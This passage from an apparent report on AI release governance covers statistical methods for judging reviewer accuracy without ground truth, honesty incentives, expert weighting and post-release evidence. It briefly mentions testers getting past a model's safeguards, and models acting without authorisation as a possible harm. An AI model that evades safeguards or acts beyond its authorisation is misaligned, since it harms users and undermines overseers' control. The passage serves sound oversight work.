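| B | 80% | 72% | 83% |
| C | 75% | 67.5% | 78% |

The blind spot lowers every reviewer's accuracy while making it look slightly higher. It also leads to the more dangerous kind of error, in which unsafe models are judged safe. A catches only 36 of every 50 unsafe models. Estimating separate error rates for safe and unsafe models wouldn't solve the problem, because when every reviewer calls an unsafe model safe, the calculation would count it as safe too.

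A fourth reviewer provides a partial check, because auditors can compare results from the four possible trios. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tried this with AI classifiers. The trios' results were consistent when the classifiers' errors were weakly correlated and conflicted when they were strongly correlated.

Comparing the estimates from different trios of reviewers can expose a blind spot that some reviewers share, but it is almost useless against one that they all share. Suppose we add reviewer D, who is 85% accurate. If only A and B share the blind spot, perhaps because they work for the same company, the trios that include both of them give an estimate of 93% for A's accuracy. The trio of A, C and D gives 81%, which is correct, and the disagreement reveals the problem. If all four share the blind spot, the three trios that include A give estimates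 of 90.7%, 90.9% and 91.0%. These are about 10 points too high, but they are so close together that no realistic number of dossiers would reveal the error.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the more radical objection that the agreement-based solution for independent judges is logically inconsistent. A reviewer's accuracy on 100 particular dossiers must be a whole number of hundredths, but the solution often contains an irrational square root. Such a result shows that the errors on those dossiers weren't exactly independent. This matters for finding the exact number of mistakes in a batch, but small chance departures from independence do little harm to an estimate of long-run accuracy. For that estimate, the shared blind spot is a much bigger concern.

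Cases that are hard for everyone also produce shared errors. *Maximum Likelihood Item Easiness Models for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (France and Batchelder, 2014) extends the approach to numerical ratings and allows for differences in difficulty and for each rater's bias. But if a model learns what is correct only from the ratings, it can measure bias only as rating higher or lower than the consensus. A mistake that every reviewer makes shifts the consensus too, so it doesn't show up as bias.

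### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum is a way of paying people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is:

score = log (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose 25% of reviewers say "withhold" when everyone predicted 15%. Their score is the natural logarithm of 25/15, or 0.51. The other 75% say "release" when everyone predicted 85%, so their score is the natural logarithm of 75/85, or −0.13.

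Reviewers can expect the highest reward for answering honestly if they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A reviewer who privately considers the model dangerous will expect more colleagues to consider it dangerous than a reviewer who considers it safe would. She will therefore expect the group to underestimate, on average, how many reviewers will answer "withhold", so her honest answer has the highest expected reward even if she thinks she is in the minority. A scheme that rewarded the most popular answer would give a reviewer who expects to be in the minority a reason to hide her view.

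The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that people start from the same beliefs, that they update them by Bayes' rule, and that the group is large enough that no single answer much changes the share of people giving each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet these assumptions, so they tested whether the method works anyway. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented.

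| Payment | Invented items people claimed to recognise |
|---|---|
| No reward for honesty or exaggeration | 20% |
| Truth serum | 14% |
| 10 cents for each item recognised | 42% |
| Truth serum and 10 cents for each item | 14% |

A second experiment with 117 people had similar results. Later evidence is much less favourable. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) randomly assigned 877 people to answer sensitive questions with the truth serum, with the truth serum and an interim payment meant to build trust, or with an ordinary incentive. People in the truth serum groups agreed less with socially undesirable statements, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. Neville and Williams conclude that their results cast "serious doubt" on the method, and say theirs is the second registered report to challenge it. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before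 the researchers collect any data, so an unwelcome result is less likely to go unpublished.

The tests measured different things, because researchers know the correct answer to a question about an invented name but can't check what people say about themselves when the question is sensitive. Still, a developer shouldn't depend on the truth serum to get honest verdicts from its employees. It is simpler to keep managers from learning who gave which verdict. Even a perfect truth serum would reward reviewers who sincerely believed the results of a faulty test.

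People's predictions of each other's answers can also help to choose between those answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) builds on the rule that the best answer to a yes-or-no question is the one more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose 80% of reviewers would call a model safe if it were safe, and 70% would still call it safe if it were unsafe, because the reassuring evidence is easier to find. If all the reviewers know these percentages and initially consider both possibilities equally likely, they will predict that about 75% will say "safe". If only 70% do, "unsafe" is more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly picks it against the majority.

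This method works on a single question, so a developer could use it for one dossier. But it would take about 350 reviewers for the gap between 70% and 75% to be twice its standard error. The method also needs at least some people to have noticed the troubling evidence. McCoy and Prelec report good results in seven studies, on subjects from art prices to skin lesions, in which some people knew more than others.

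### Predicting the other panel

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts that nobody can check in time. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that if you expect the other group to work hard and report its best estimate, your best strategy is to do the same.

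The researchers acknowledge that forecasters can also win the prize for matching answers without doing any work. If three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, for example, they could all answer zero. To prevent this, the researchers propose including at least one person whom everybody knows to be conscientious. If the others must match that person's answer to win, they have to do the work too.

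Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has found an important article gains nothing from it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or 0.5%. With a team of eight, that chance would be 43%. On release panels of that size, the only person to spot a flaw would often have a reason to forecast as if they hadn't.

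The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, whose answers were known within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and the third received prizes by lottery. The group rewarded for matching the panel was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, with median errors of −0.52 and −0.53 on a standardised scale where lower is better. The lottery group's median error was −0.34. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave around their estimates, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

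That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make an effort, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because participants knew that the panel they were trying to match had a record of accuracy on similar questions. No panel has such a record for AI catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for risks to humanity's survival, and argue that even modest gains in knowledge, limited to the next one to five years, could save many lives.

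Reciprocal scoring also interferes with a noise audit. People rewarded for matching one another will probably give more similar answers, whether or not they become more accurate. Auditors should therefore collect each reviewer's own estimate first and measure the spread of those estimates.

### Testing the experts on other questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that checks experts' estimates against the truth rather than against one another. The organiser asks each expert seed questions, which resemble the real question but have answers that the organiser already knows or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate, a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, and a high value that the truth should exceed only 5% of the time.

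These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, five true answers fall in each of the two middle ranges. The second expert is overconfident, with three true answers below the low value, two in each middle range and three above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It is about 0.55 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second.

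The method multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated just by giving very wide ones. The product is the expert's weight in the combined answer to the real question. If both experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get about 300 times the weight of the second.

Unlike the agreement methods, Cooke's method doesn't require independent errors. If every expert underestimates how quickly attackers get past safeguards, their answers to the seed questions will show it. But the weights depend partly on luck. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one's calibration score will still be more than double the other's about half of the time.

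The more serious difficulty is finding seed questions that resemble the real one. A developer could ask how many of 20 novices will finish a laboratory procedure, or how many hours a new team of testers will need to get past a model's refusals, and learn the answers within weeks. But someone who estimates testing times well may know little about whether criminals would use the model, or how much damage they would do, and the method may still give that person most of the weight.

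Little is known about whether accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* treats the relationship between short-term and medium-term accuracy as an open question, which the institute hopes to answer as forecasts for 2030 come due. Until then, a good record on questions that take months to settle is only modest evidence of good judgment about risks that may take decades to appear.

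### What happens soon after release

A release does produce some early evidence. Each kind bears on a different judgment in the dossier.

| Early signal | Judgment it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets past the safeguards | The refusals and monitoring are strong enough | Few people may have tried, or successful attackers may keep quiet |
| Someone uses the model to cause harm, or it acts without authorisation | Such events will be rare or minor | Victims may not know that a model was involved |
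| Testers find a new dangerous ability | The model is below a threshold | Better software built since the release may explain the result |
| The developer adds restrictions | The original conditions were strict enough | The developer may be responding to a new rule or bad publicity |
| The developer lifts restrictions | The original conditions were stricter than necessary | The developer may want more customers |

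Broken safeguards are the most useful of these signals, because they can contradict a specific claim within days. AISI's researchers took six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. A survey of reviewers could not have shown this, but the result doesn't establish whether releasing the model was wrong.

Comparing incident counts requires knowing how many people used each system and how thoroughly its developer looked for incidents. Ten incidents among a million users suggest a lower risk than ten among a thousand, and a developer that investigates every complaint will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Someone who compares raw counts could conclude that the more careful developer made the worse decision.

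Changes in restrictions are the weakest evidence, because the developer makes them itself. If it loosens access after three months without incident, it may have learned that its original caution was unnecessary, or it may have applied a more lenient standard to the same evidence. The change is informative only if the developer records what it learned in the meantime.

### Forty releases without a catastrophe

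A lack of reported harm is also evidence, and METR gave it some weight when it counted months of public use in favour of Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. How much weight it deserves depends on how common the harm would be if the judgment were wrong.

Suppose developers have made 40 comparable, independent releases and none has led to a catastrophe. If each release had a chance *r* of causing one, the probability of this record would be (1 − *r*)⁴⁰. The upper limit on *r* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 7.2%. A common shortcut approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of releases, which gives 3/40, or 7.5%.

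Forty releases without a catastrophe are still compatible with a risk of up to about 7.5% per release, which nobody would accept. The risk may be far lower, but 40 releases are too few to show that. Developers would need about 3,000 such releases to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000. Forty releases also can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one ten times as high, because the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 96% at the lower risk and still 67% at the higher one.

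We would learn even less from real releases. If people recognised only half of the catastrophes that AI models caused, the ceiling would double to about 15%. If the 40 releases were ten groups of nearly identical models, and the models in each group would succeed or fail together, the ceiling would be about 26%. The newest releases have also had less time to cause harm.

### Forecasts made before the decision

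Reviewers can interpret early signals afterwards to fit the decision they favored. A reviewer who approved a model can say they always expected someone to break its safeguards, and one who opposed the release can call any incident proof that they were right. Developers should ask every reviewer to forecast several signals before the decision, with a date and a rule for judging each forecast. An outside auditor should keep the forecasts so that nobody can revise them.

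| Event to forecast | Deadline | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A new team gets past the refusals on at least half of a fixed list of requests within 40 hours | 1 month | The testing team |
| A repeat of the tests, with the best software then available, puts the model above a threshold that the dossier said it hadn't reached | 6 months | An outside tester |
| At least one incident meets a written definition of serious harm | 6 months | The auditor |
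| The developer narrows access because of misuse | 12 months | The auditor, from the developer's records |

The first two events depend on a fixed amount of effort, so their absence is also informative. The last event should never be the only one forecast, because it is easier to manipulate: a developer that wants a good record can refuse to narrow access.

The wording of a forecasting question also has to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might expect more deaths with a mandate, even if masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, reviewers might predict more incidents after a restricted release because companies restrict their most dangerous models. Reviewers should therefore forecast each event twice,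 once assuming the company releases this model in full on a stated day, and once assuming it releases the same model with the proposed restrictions. Only the forecasts for the option the company chooses can be scored.

A simple measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If one reviewer gave a 20% chance that testers would get past the refusals and another gave 70%, and the testers succeeded, their scores are 0.64 and 0.09. Lower is better, but one event is weak evidence of who is the better judge. Suppose such events happen 30% of the time, and one reviewer always says 30% while another always says 50%. The first reviewer's score is better by only 0.04 per forecast on average, and it would take about 84 independent forecasts, or 21 releases with four forecasts each, for that difference to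 be twice its standard error.

The panel's average can reveal a problem sooner. If the reviewers' forecasts average 20% over 30 independent events, about six of those events should happen. If 15 do, the panel has underestimated the danger, however closely its members agreed. This comparison shows the average error, which no noise audit can detect, at least for events of this kind. Settled forecasts can also serve as seed questions for the next release, and they are closer to its subject matter than questions about oil prices or the weather.
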